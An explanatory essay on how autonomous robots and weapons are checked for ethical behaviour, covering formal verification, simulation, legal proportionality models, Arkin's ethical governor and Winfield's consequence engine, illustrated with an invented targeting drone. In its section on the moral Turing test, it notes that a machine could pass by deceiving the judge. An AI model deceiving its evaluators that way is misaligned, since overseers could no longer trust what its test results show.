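# Testing whether autonomous robots and weapons behave ethically: code analysis, simulation and their limits

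## What it means to check a robot's ethical behaviour

An autonomous robot chooses at least some of its own actions while it runs, without a person steering it. Driverless cars are the familiar example, and some weapons are autonomous too. Earlier robots mostly worked in closed-off spaces or could do little damage. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) points out that driverless cars operate in open spaces and can do serious damage. When a machine moves among people and can hurt them, its makers, its users and the authorities all want evidence that it will act acceptably.

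Researchers have proposed two main ways to get evidence about whether a robot behaves ethically. One is to analyse its decision code mathematically, and the other is to run the code through simulated situations and score what the robot does. In this work, "ethical behaviour" means only conduct that meets requirements people have drawn from moral or legal rules, so researchers can check for it without first settling whether a robot could have a conscience.

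### From sensor readings to actions

In an invented example, a drone searches an area for military vehicles. When it finds one, it can mark it, and a munition then flies to the mark with no further human decision. The drone's one restriction is that it must not mark a target within 100 metres of a civilian. All numbers given for the drone are also invented.

The drone's camera and heat sensor produce a brightness and a temperature for every pixel. Recognition software, usually a neural network trained on labelled images, turns those numbers into scored guesses, such as "armoured vehicle, 0.94" and "person 80 metres from the vehicle, 0.55". A threshold then turns each guess into a plain statement that the decision program can use. If the threshold is 0.6, the software rejects the guess that there is a person, and the program stores "no civilian within 100 metres". Engineers call such stored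 statements the robot's beliefs, a technical term that doesn't imply a mind. The program next lists its options (mark the vehicle, circle for another look, move on), removes any that its rules forbid, and carries out the highest-ranked of the rest. In this case it marks a vehicle with a person standing 80 metres away, even though its rules contain no mistake.

Someone chose the threshold, and Charisi and colleagues note that there are many ways to turn continuous sensor values into statements a program can reason about. They describe this conversion as a general problem for robots that follow explicit ethical rules. In one design they describe, the decision program holds a ranking of principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". Other components label each available action with the principles it would violate, and the program takes the least bad action. Even with a perfect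 ranking, the program can choose badly if the labels are wrong, because it relies entirely on them.

A robot's behaviour depends on its surroundings as well as its code. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, lists common problems: sensor input is noisy, object recognition is often statistical, and a robot's built-in map becomes unreliable if it isn't updated when the world changes. Suppose the drone works over open desert, where one vehicle in 100 has a civilian nearby and the drone detects that civilian 99 times in 100. If it marks every vehicle near which it detects nobody, it will wrongly mark about one vehicle in 10,000. In a town, where one vehicle in four has a civilian nearby and walls and awnings cut the detection rate to 70 in 100, the same code will wrongly mark 7.5 vehicles in every 100, which is 750 times the desert rate.

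A claim that a drone behaves well must specify the environment it operates in. That environment is harder to specify in war, because an enemy works to change it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that hacking, spoofed signals and deliberate deception, which are far rarer in peacetime, make these systems inherently less reliable in armed conflict.

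### Verification and validation, proof and simulation

Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks that the requirements and the system fit what people need in real use. Luckcuck repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal version, in which engineers doing verification ask "Am I building the product right?" and those doing validation ask "Am I building the right product?"

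For the drone, verification means checking whether it ever marks a target with a civilian within 100 metres. Validation means checking, among other things, whether 100 metres is the right distance. If the munition throws fragments 150 metres, a drone that always obeys its rule is still unfit for use. Both tasks need a requirement precise enough to check, so Charisi and colleagues treat specification as a separate task that comes first.

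Mathematical analysis of code, known as formal verification, belongs to the first job. The most common kind is model checking, which automatically searches every possible run of a program, or of a simplified model of it, for a violation of a stated property. Suppose the drone's decision program works from ten yes-or-no beliefs. A model checker can go through all 1,024 combinations and confirm that none leads from "civilian within 100 metres" to "mark", while a tester who tries 200 of them might miss a combination that does.

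But this proof starts from the belief that a civilian is near, so it doesn't cover the person who scored 0.55, about whom the system never formed that belief. To cover that person too, the proof would have to include the neural network and the pixels it processes. Charisi and colleagues judge fully formal verification unrealistic for complete, complex systems, partly because of learned components like this one and partly because of the systems' size. They think engineers can still prove things about core parts of a system, and that such proofs count as some evidence. Because of the same difficulty, Luckcuck recommends that engineers write the high-level decisions as explicit logical rules, confine machine learning to jobs such as vision, and design the system so that a failure in the learned part does not spread to the behaviour of the whole.

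Simulation can test the whole path from pixels to action. The simulator generates a street, a vehicle and a person, feeds artificial sensor readings to the drone's software and records what the drone does. Because the simulator holds the person's true position, a tester can see that the drone marked a vehicle 80 metres from a civilian, regardless of what the drone's software had stored. However, the result covers only the scenes that somebody built and ran.

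Simulation is useful because physical tests are slow to set up and can endanger the testers, especially early on. There is also some evidence that even crude simulators work well. Luckcuck cites work by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who tried to reproduce 33 bugs from a robot's field test in a low-fidelity simulation and succeeded with all but one. This is encouraging for finding software faults, but the result concerns one robot, and reproducing a known bug is easier than finding a new one. It also gives little guidance on whether a simulated crowd resembles a real one closely enough to test a weapon's restraint.

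### Testing what a robot does, or how it gets there

A test can cover a machine's behaviour alone or also the reasoning behind it, though some machines don't reason. The philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four classes in 2006, which the roboticist Alan Winfield explains with examples in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). A knife is an ethical impact agent because people can judge it by its good or bad effects. A blunt plastic airline knife is an implicit ethical agent because its designers made it less dangerous, and so is a robot that stops when someone steps in front of it. An explicit ethical agent reasons about ethics when choosing an action. A full ethical agent makes moral judgements and can justify them, and the only ones Winfield knows of are adult humans of sound mind.

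Winfield places his own laboratory robot in the explicit class. The robot uses a component he calls a consequence engine to simulate the outcome of each action open to it, then applies rules for minimising harm. He concedes that it is an "ethical zombie", compelled to follow those rules and unable to defend its choices afterwards. One could fairly doubt that a harm calculation amounts to reasoning about ethics, but the label matters less to a tester than having an intermediate step to inspect.

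The invented drone with a fixed veto at 100 metres is an implicit agent. The natural test is to put a civilian at 80 metres and watch what the drone does. A second version that estimates the civilian harm from each option and weighs the estimates before it acts would be an explicit agent in Moor's sense, and a tester could check its estimates as well as its action.

The extra check is useful because a robot can do the right thing for a bad reason. Suppose the second drone leaves a tank unmarked with a civilian nearby, and its log shows that it had mistaken the tank for a tractor. It passes a test of behaviour alone, but it may well mark the tank the next time it recognises it. The opposite also happens when a drone marks a vehicle while a man lies hidden under a tarpaulin that no sensor could penetrate. The outcome is terrible, but the harm estimate was sound given everything the drone had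 detected.

Charisi and colleagues discuss an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, that would store the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning so that investigators could work out why the robot chose wrongly. The record helps only if people can read it, which is fairly easy with rules and logical statements but not with the internal values of a neural network.

### Autonomous weapons and the law they operate under

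An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and find it in the definitions of the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, among others. The US definition includes weapons that a supervisor could step in and stop. The standard definition doesn't require sophisticated software, so landmines qualify. Lundgren and Wood consider it too broad for most purposes, because it would arguably include a propaganda chatbot that picks its own audience, but they accept something close to it as a base for narrower definitions. It is also too broad for planning tests, since a pressure fuse and a neural network need very different checks.

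Governments have been moving toward a similar view. In September 2026 the 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms, agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Italy's disarmament mission (2026). Shortly before the text was adopted, the chair of the expert group put on record the understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. He also distinguished attacks in which the people carrying them out select a particular group of targets, such as one formation, from attacks in which they give the weapon a category and it determines which objects to engage. Giving the weapon a category in this way does not exclude it from the definition. The invented drone fits the second case because its operators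 give it the category "military vehicles" and it chooses the targets.

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, sets three main rules for attacks. Distinction permits attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. The drone's 100-metre rule is a crude substitute for these rules, which are hard to turn into pass-or-fail tests.

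The law imposes these duties on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines", according to the expert group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). A commander must therefore answer for strikes whose exact target, time and place the weapon will determine later. The ICRC concludes that the commander has to assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. It thinks this is possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings. The assessment also depends on what the commander knows about the weapon, most of which has to come from testing: whether its target profile (the pattern of shape, heat or movement that triggers a strike) matches only lawful targets, how accurately the sensors detect that pattern, how reliable the software is, and how accurately the munition lands.

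According to the ICRC, militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a human supervisor. These limits have so far kept the problem small. The hypothetical drone has a harder task because people may walk past the tanks it targets. The tanks themselves are fairly easy to judge, since a tank is a military objective by its nature and remains one from launch to strike.

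The December 2025 draft called on states to test such weapons with "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". A July 2026 draft referred to testing in realistic and variable environments, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep that requirement. Diplomats therefore already expect a responsible state to use simulation.

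### The chain from requirement to approval

Anyone who concludes from tests that the drone is fit for use is relying on six things at once.

1. The requirement captures what ought to hold the drone back. It fails if it mentions only civilians, because the law also protects wounded and surrendering soldiers.
2. The code meets the requirement. It fails if a programmer measured the 100 metres from the drone instead of from the target.
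3. The test scenarios include the situations that matter. They fail if every simulated civilian stands upright in daylight.
4. The score rewards the right conduct. A score that only counts wrongful marks gives full points to a drone that never marks anything.
5. The inference from simulator to field holds. It fails if real heat images are blurrier than simulated ones, or if the drone ends up somewhere unlike the places in the tests.
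6. The approval stays within the evidence. Desert tests do not support permission to fly over a town, whatever the state's legal review of the weapon concludes.

The conclusion depends on all six links, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each link, and treats the links as independent, should be only about 53 per cent sure that all six hold (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

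The same people often work on several links, so a mistake at one link is less likely to be caught at another than the assumption of independence suggests. A team that never thought of shepherds asleep beside a parked vehicle will leave them out of both the requirement and the scenarios, and the results will look faultless. Extra work on one link also cannot make up for a fault in another. A million more simulated flights would give a much better estimate of how the drone behaves in those simulated scenes, but would not help establish whether 100 metres is far enough.

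## Writing ethical requirements that a test can pass or fail

A tester needs a requirement that every recorded run either meets or breaks. "Avoid endangering civilians" is too vague, because two people can watch the same run and disagree about whether the drone complied. Charisi and colleagues list three forms a usable ethical requirement could take: a set of formal rules, a set of example scenarios that each test a particular choice, or a statistical limit on behaviour across many test cases. They found that none was clearly better than the others. Rules are the closest to what engineers already know how to check, and the simplest kind is a prohibition.

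### A prohibition and its gaps

The invented drone's restriction reads: always, if a civilian is within 100 metres of the target, do not mark. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system changes over time:

□ (civilian within 100 m → ¬mark)

The box means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". The drone breaks the rule if it marks a target at any moment when a civilian is near. A short program can search a flight log for such a moment. The formula still leaves several decisions open.

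"Civilian within 100 m" could mean that a person is there or that the drone has stored a belief that one is. If the drone marks a vehicle while an undetected person is 80 metres away, it complies with the rule about beliefs but breaks the rule about people. No sensor finds everyone, so every drone will eventually break the rule about people. To be usable, that rule needs a tolerance, such as one wrongful mark per 10,000 vehicles in a stated kind of terrain. Charisi and colleagues mention this kind of statistical limit, and whoever sets it has to say openly how many wrongful marks are acceptable.

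The word "civilian" also needs a definition that a machine can apply, perhaps "a person without a uniform or a weapon". That definition would misclassify a farmer with a rifle and an unarmed soldier in a tracksuit. Charisi and colleagues argue that programmers can implement abstract terms only by reducing them to one clear interpretation. A test based on such a definition measures how well the drone applies it, which may differ from how well the drone spares civilians.

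Fragments from a munition thin out gradually, and nothing physical changes at 100 metres. Somebody set the limit there by deciding that the risk to a person was acceptable at 101 metres but not at 99.

Finally, rules can conflict. Suppose the drone has a second rule requiring it to mark any vehicle firing on friendly troops, and a tank opens fire with a civilian sheltering 60 metres away. Whatever the drone does, it breaks a rule, so the checker reports a failure.

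### Ranking the outcomes

Ranking the rules settles such conflicts. If the civilian rule ranks above the rule about friendly troops, the drone should hold off, and a tester can mark that as correct. Charisi and colleagues report that Germany's transport ministry announced a plan for a basic policy for cars that would rank avoiding injury to people above avoiding damage to property, and would forbid cars from classifying people by age or size.

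A strict ranking does not account for how severe each harm is. If avoiding injury always comes before avoiding damage, a car must wreck a parked lorry to spare a pedestrian a bruise. Numerical weights would allow trade-offs, but someone would have to choose them.

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) tried to extract the ranking from cases on which ethicists agree. An ethicist compares two actions and scores how far each satisfies or violates several duties. The program then searches for the most general rule that fits all the answers. In one example, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. When the driver weaves in and out of the lane on a clear road, taking control scores +1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, and leaving the driver alone scores the reverse. The ethicist prefers taking control in this case, but prefers leaving the driver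 alone when the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital.

The program produced a rule from six such cases. Under this rule, an action is preferable if it meets any one of five conditions, such as doing better at keeping the car in its lane or at preventing imminent harm to people.

This rule fits all six cases but can contradict itself in others. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to miss a child. Under the rule, taking control is preferable because it keeps the car in its lane, but leaving the driver alone is also preferable because it prevents harm, so each action ranks above the other. The Andersons acknowledge that six cases don't cover every situation a car might face, and they expect further cases to refine the rule. An explicit ranking at least lets an engineer search for such contradictions before anyone builds the machine.

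### Obligations and Intel's driving rules

People take for granted that breaking one duty often creates another, but prohibitions and rankings both leave this out. For example, if the drone wrongly marks a vehicle, it ought to withdraw the mark before the munition arrives.

Temporal logic handles duties badly. Its box operator, □, normally means "always". □p therefore implies p, since whatever holds at every moment holds now. If an engineer uses □p to mean "the drone ought to do p", the same rule implies that whatever ought to happen does happen, and nobody ever breaks a duty. The engineer can't reason about what should happen after a breach either. "It ought not to mark the vehicle" and "it marked the vehicle" become a contradiction, and in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, including both "withdraw the mark" and "mark another vehicle".

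The formula can still find breaches in a log. An engineer can also add a separate rule requiring the drone to withdraw any wrongful mark, but then has to foresee each kind of breach and write its remedy by hand. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, wanted a logic that derives the remedy. They chose the philosopher John Horty's version of deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission.

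An engineer using it starts with a tree of possible futures, which branches wherever the car or another road user can act, and gives every complete future a numerical value. Each action leaves some of the futures open and closes off the others. One action dominates another if it leads to better results whatever the other road users do, and an action is optimal if no other action dominates it. The car then has an obligation to ensure A exactly when every optimal action guarantees A:

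Ought(A) holds if and only if K ⊆ |A| for every optimal action K

Here K is the set of futures that the action leaves open, and |A| is the set of futures in which A is true.

An earlier paper, *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020), analyzes overtaking. A car behind a slower one can stay there or pull out into the oncoming lane. Staying has the higher value because it removes the risk of a head-on crash, so the car ought not to change lanes. If it pulls out anyway, the most valuable futures are those in which it gets back quickly, and from this the logic derives a new obligation to return within two time steps, without anyone having to write that rule.

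The method leaves much of the ethical judgment to the designer, who still has to choose the values. It also produces some odd obligations, because anything true of all the optimal futures counts as one. The car could have an obligation about its motor's energy consumption, for example, merely because the safest futures happen to be alike in that respect. The checking program that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas built establishes only which obligations a design has, so engineers must show separately that the car meets them.

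Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried the logic on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a proposal from Intel's Mobileye division that aims for zero accidents if every car follows it. Under its six rules, a car must not hit anyone from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must wait for others to give right of way, must take care where visibility is limited, must avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another, and must not wait forever for a perfect gap when changing lanes. They left out the visibility rule and the accident-avoidance rule, which comes nearest to an ethical dilemma, because they judged both too vague to formalise.

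The rules they did formalise needed repairs. Traffic stops if every car waits for right of way and none has to give it, so they added a duty on the group to let one of them go. Their first version of the ban on taking right of way absurdly obliged a car sliding helplessly across a wet junction to make everyone else yield. The gap rule in their 2020 paper forbids a car to hold out for the perfect gap, but the 2021 version only permits it not to wait for one, so a car that always waits fails the first version and passes the second.

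Their main finding is that Intel's proposal permits a car to help cause a crash between two others. The proposal holds a car responsible only for collisions that involve itself. Yet a driver who brakes repeatedly can cause the car behind to brake too, and a third car to hit the second. Intel's position is, in effect, that a car need not refrain from bringing about such an accident. In this logic, deliberately failing to refrain from something is equivalent to doing it, so the rules permit the car to bring the accident about.

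I would not read this as proof that cars following Intel's rules are dangerous in traffic.

Under this logic, a car brings about a crash only if its action guarantees one, and repeated braking usually just makes a crash more likely. The finding still shows that rules that sound responsible can permit conduct their drafters would probably reject, and that formalising the rules can expose this before any test drive.

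### Distinction and proportionality, element by element

The law of war is harder to formalise than six driving rules. Its main provisions on attacks, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), each combine facts that a simulator can record with questions that somebody has to judge.

| Legal element | What a tester can measure | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The object is a military objective | Vehicle type, position, movement, whether it is firing | Whether a civilian object, such as a bridge, contributes enough to military action at that time |
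| The person is a lawful target | Uniform, visible weapon, location | Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities |
| The person is still fighting | Posture, speed, raised hands | Whether a gesture means surrender, or a wound has put a soldier out of action |
| Expected civilian harm | People within the blast radius, predicted casualties, damage to buildings | How to compare different kinds of harm, and how far to follow indirect effects |
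| Anticipated military advantage | Chance of destroying the target | What its destruction is worth to the operation |
| The harm is not excessive | Nothing beyond the measurements above | Whether the advantage justifies the harm |

Surrender is hard to test because it can be ambiguous and can be reversed. A simulator can show a soldier with raised hands and record whether the drone attacks him. But a soldier who drops his rifle and lies flat may be surrendering or taking cover, and he loses his protection if he then tries to escape.

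Direct participation in hostilities is harder to test, because the evidence may not be visible. A civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in the fighting. If a man carries a crate towards a gun position, it matters whether the crate holds shells or bread, but the two can look the same on camera. The simulator's designer knows what is in the crate but still has to decide whether carrying it counts as direct participation, so the test measures whether the drone's classification matches the designer's judgment.

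"Excessive" has no numerical definition in the treaty. In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) point out that any commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten. It is much less clear whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. They write that equally reasonable commanders could disagree about whether to attack if the enemy's high command met in either building. The legal standard, which allows for such disagreement, is what a reasonable attacker would have decided in the same circumstances.

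### A formal model of lawful targeting

Zurek and colleagues nevertheless built a model of a device that applies these rules, based on the steps NATO commanders follow to choose targets. The device lists its available decisions, each a combination of target, weapon and method of delivery. It removes those aimed at unlawful targets, predicts the possible results of the rest, and scores each result for military advantage and effect on civilians. For each decision, it multiplies the scores by the probability of each result and adds up the weighted scores. It then puts the remaining decisions through explicit legal tests and checks them against weapons treaties and the commander's goals. If several pass, the device ranks them by military advantage, and if none passes, it does not attack.

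A companion paper, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, gives the proportionality test in its simplest form. An attack is legal if

IH / MA ≤ p

where IH is the expected incidental harm to civilians, MA is the expected military advantage, and p is the highest acceptable ratio. A second test, for the duty to minimise harm, selects the decision with the lowest ratio. A third says that when two targets offer a similar advantage, the device must choose the one that endangers civilians less.

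Suppose the invented drone can have a tank struck at once, with a 70 per cent chance that no civilian dies, a 20 per cent chance that one does and a 10 per cent chance that three do. The expected number of deaths is 0.5. The strike has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the tank, which is worth 10 points, so the expected advantage is 9 and the ratio of deaths to advantage is about 0.056. Waiting for the road to clear cuts the expected deaths to 0.06 and the chance of success to 60 per cent, for a ratio of 0.01. If p is 0.1, both options are legal and the drone should wait. But the treaty doesn't set p or the tank's value, and if the tank is worth 5 points instead of 10, the ratio for striking at once doubles to 0.11 and the attack becomes illegal.

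The formulas have other problems. A 1-in-200 chance of killing 100 people also comes to 0.5 expected deaths, so the model treats it like the strike above, though many people would not. A pointless attack on an abandoned truck in empty desert may have the lowest ratio of all. The 2023 model addresses this by letting the commander set a minimum military advantage.

Critics have long argued that no machine could apply distinction or proportionality. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, concludes that no known ethical governor (a component that screens a robot's proposed actions against rules) could make the inferences needed to judge proportionality. Zurek and colleagues concede much of this. They assume that the device can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, though they expect this to be feasible soon only for easier tasks, such as telling military aircraft from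 civilian ones. They also call the scoring of harm and advantage the most controversial part of their approach, and consider it the main difficulty, more than balancing the two.

They reply that human commanders can't explain in detail how they weigh each death either, and that the law requires only a reasonable judgement. A commander could also supply the scores and let the machine do the arithmetic. Or the machine could learn to score from examples that people have labelled, though Zurek and colleagues leave open whether that would amount to human control.

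The model is useful to a tester because it separates the rule from the scores the rule uses. Anyone can check whether the device applied IH / MA ≤ p correctly to the scores it had, but checking the scores themselves requires someone else's scores for comparison.

### Where the right answers come from

In software engineering, a test oracle is whatever decides whether a test result is right. The simulator can do this for the 100-metre rule by calculating a distance, but a group of people has to judge what is "excessive", and they disagree.

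A test can't be more reliable than its answer key. If a panel of experts writes the key and answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, a drone that always chose correctly would score only 90 per cent, while a drone that gave the panel's answers, mistakes included, would score 100.

The Andersons' evaluation of their program shows the effect in real data. They put 28 dilemmas to five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project, and compared the answers with the program's. The dilemmas covered reminding patients to take medication, accepting a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent. However, the Andersons had trained the program on about 60 per cent of the dilemmas. The project's own ethicist also agreed with the program every time, and without that ethicist the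 figure is 95 of 112, or 85 per cent.

In all 28 dilemmas, the program gave the same answer as most of the five ethicists. No other set of answers could have scored higher, so the missing 12 per cent is due entirely to disagreement among the ethicists, who were unanimous in only 17 dilemmas. The Andersons suggest that rewording the questions to bring out the relevant ethical features would improve the result. That might work, but it would also show the ethicists more of the program's analysis of each case.

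The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Applied to weapons, this would rule out letting a drone decide whether to strike the hotel. It also suggests a more modest test, which uses only cases where the experts agree and requires the drone to refer the rest to a person. Such a test could catch a drone that would level a full hospital to destroy one truck. We would learn little from it about cases where experts disagree, and the drone would have to recognise those cases in order to refer them.

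Nallur finds that researchers often test ethical machines on dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one, and count the machine as a success if it resolves the dilemma in a particular way. These dilemmas are famous because people disagree about the right answer, so they make poor pass-or-fail tests. Nallur finds no agreed way to validate ethical machines objectively, and suggests working out ethics for one domain at a time.

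### The moral Turing test

Another approach asks people to compare the machine with a human, so it doesn't need a list of correct answers. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a version in which the conversation is about morality. They also described a comparative version, in which the judge decides whether the machine is less moral than the person. This work inspired the Andersons, who compared chosen actions instead of conversation.

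Language models have made the conversational version much easier to pass. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023) compared advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on dilemmas from his *New York Times* column. Scientific American reports that students, ethics experts and 100 people recruited online found "no significant difference" in value between the two. That is a strong result for written advice, but it doesn't show that a drone would act ethically when it has to interpret a blurred heat image.

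In *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, Thomas and Hussain (2023) mainly object that the Moral Turing Test measures how well a machine talks about morality, when morality is mostly about what one does. They note that Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz had also called the test insufficient without morally significant actions. Arnold and Scheutz also object to imitation as a standard, even when the test includes actions. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge or by reasoning badly, and matching a human may be too low a bar for a machine that could do better. They would replace the test with verification of a transparent reasoning process that reliably predicts what the machine will do.

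*The Moral Turing Test* (2024) argues that passing the behavioural test is sufficient, but not necessary, for a machine to count as acting morally. This answers the complaint that the test would exclude machines whose morality looks unlike ours. The argument is less useful to someone approving a weapon, who needs to know whether good behaviour in the test will continue outside it. Verification addresses that question more directly, but it needs a requirement to verify against, and nobody has yet written one for surrender, direct participation or excessive harm that avoids the need for human judgement.

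## Robots that simulate or screen their own actions

Some researchers have put a robot's ethical requirements in a separate software component that checks each action before the robot carries it out, so that engineers can inspect them without also inspecting the parts that plan routes, recognise objects and steer. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, argue that such a component can act as a fail-safe and that engineers can examine it independently of the rest of the robot. For example, Ronald Arkin's ethical governor checks a proposed attack against a list of rules, and Alan Winfield's consequence engine predicts the results of each available action.

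### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the governor with US Army funding to test his view that robots could eventually fight more humanely than soldiers. He named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Arkin's governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that performs them, and it can block any lethal action.

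Arkin's group calls its rules constraints. A constraint is either a prohibition, drawn from the laws of war or the rules of engagement (a force's own orders about when to fire), or an obligation, drawn only from the rules of engagement. Each one has a plain-language description for the operator, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical condition. In Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, the prohibition on attacking cultural property has this condition:

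TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" means the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. When the robot's controller proposes an attack, the governor works through four steps.

1. It turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into statements such as "the target is within the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It checks every active prohibition, and blocks the attack if the condition of any of them is true.
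3. It checks the obligations, and blocks the attack unless at least one applies. An attack that breaks no law still needs an order that calls for it.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a way to attack that keeps the harm within a limit. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

After a block the robot resumes its mission, and the governor reports which constraint was responsible.

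To estimate harm, the program takes the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every position from which the robot could release it. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, predicts the casualties and structural damage for the others, and keeps the least harmful one. It then looks up in a table how much collateral damage the target's level of military necessity allows: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. If the best position would still do too much damage, the program repeats the search with a less effective weapon.

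The table replaces the treaty's word "excessive" with hypothetical values chosen by Arkin's group. At level 5 it permits every category of damage, so there is no upper limit on damage if the target is important enough. That can't be a correct reading of proportionality, though a lawyer could fix it by changing one cell.

### What the simulated missions assumed

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone whose controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one mission, modelled loosely on a real event, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral inside a kill zone. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack.

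In another mission, the drone found a convoy with a hospital to one side, a full apartment building to another and a taxi nearby. The drone was obliged to engage convoys. The program found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would damage neither building but might kill the people in the taxi, and the governor allowed the attack.

The search stops at the first weapon that meets the limit, so the program never compared the bomb with a smaller weapon. In the group's invented figures, the bomb endangered civilians within 2,000 feet and a Hellfire missile only those within 20 feet, but the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and the missile only 20 per cent. A commander might still prefer the bomb, but the duty to minimise civilian harm, as Kwik and his co-authors formalise it, requires comparing the two.

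Both demonstrations began after the simulated drone had correctly identified its targets, which is the hardest part. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume accurate identification, and that it was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations" when they wrote. They expected machines to outperform people eventually, thanks to faster processing, more kinds of sensor and data from many vantage points.

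The design attaches a level of certainty to each target identification. If this is below a threshold that somebody sets before the mission, the robot may not attack but can manoeuvre for a better look. This doesn't help with things the sensors miss altogether. If neither the sensors nor the map shows the hospital, the prohibition doesn't apply and the attack can go ahead. Similarly, the rule that stopped the attack on the funeral applied to the cemetery, so it would not have protected the same mourners in an open field.

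Arkin's group also built a component that reacts to mistakes. After each strike it compares the actual damage with the estimate and, if the damage was worse, raises a number called "guilt". (They stress that the robot feels nothing.) As the number rises the robot loses the use of its weapons, the most destructive first, until at a set maximum it can't fire for the rest of the mission. In one simulated mission, a strike that the robot had predicted would harm no civilians killed two and damaged a building. With a maximum of 100, the calculation was:

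0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The two deaths contribute 2 points before scaling, the excess over the permitted civilian casualties contributes 50, and the building contributes 25. The multiplier of 0.75 reflects the mission's importance. A more important mission would have a lower multiplier, so the same deaths would produce less guilt. A friendly casualty has infinite weight, so a single one would disarm the robot at once. The group calls all these numbers arbitrary placeholders. Even with better numbers, the correction comes only after people have died, and in this mission the robot depended on ground forces to report the deaths.

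Researchers are still building governors. Arkin told Robohub that his group was using a version for health care, and *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) applies the idea to a robot arm. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues wrote nine rules for a humanoid that coaches diabetic patients through rehabilitation. Each rule has a default and a list of exceptions, and the robot follows the last exception that applies. If a patient stops exercising, for instance, the default is to wait a minute and show the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot offers encouragement instead, and if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

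Their component chose the correct response in all 750 test cases, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. As in Arkin's missions, though, the test supplied facts that a robot would normally have to perceive for itself. A program entered conditions such as "the user has physical issues", and the answer key came from the same rules the component applies. The result is good evidence that the software applies its rules as written, but the test didn't measure whether the robot can recognise a patient in pain.

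### Winfield's consequence engine

A governor like Arkin's needs a rule written for the situation, but Winfield's robot predicts the outcome and needs only a way to score it. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a hypothetical case in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot simulates each of its possible actions, along with the person's likely path, and scores the outcome for both of them: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for falling into the hole.

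| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, the person falls in |

A short rule then filters the actions. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest score for the person. Here it goes right and bumps into the person, although standing still would have kept it perfectly safe.

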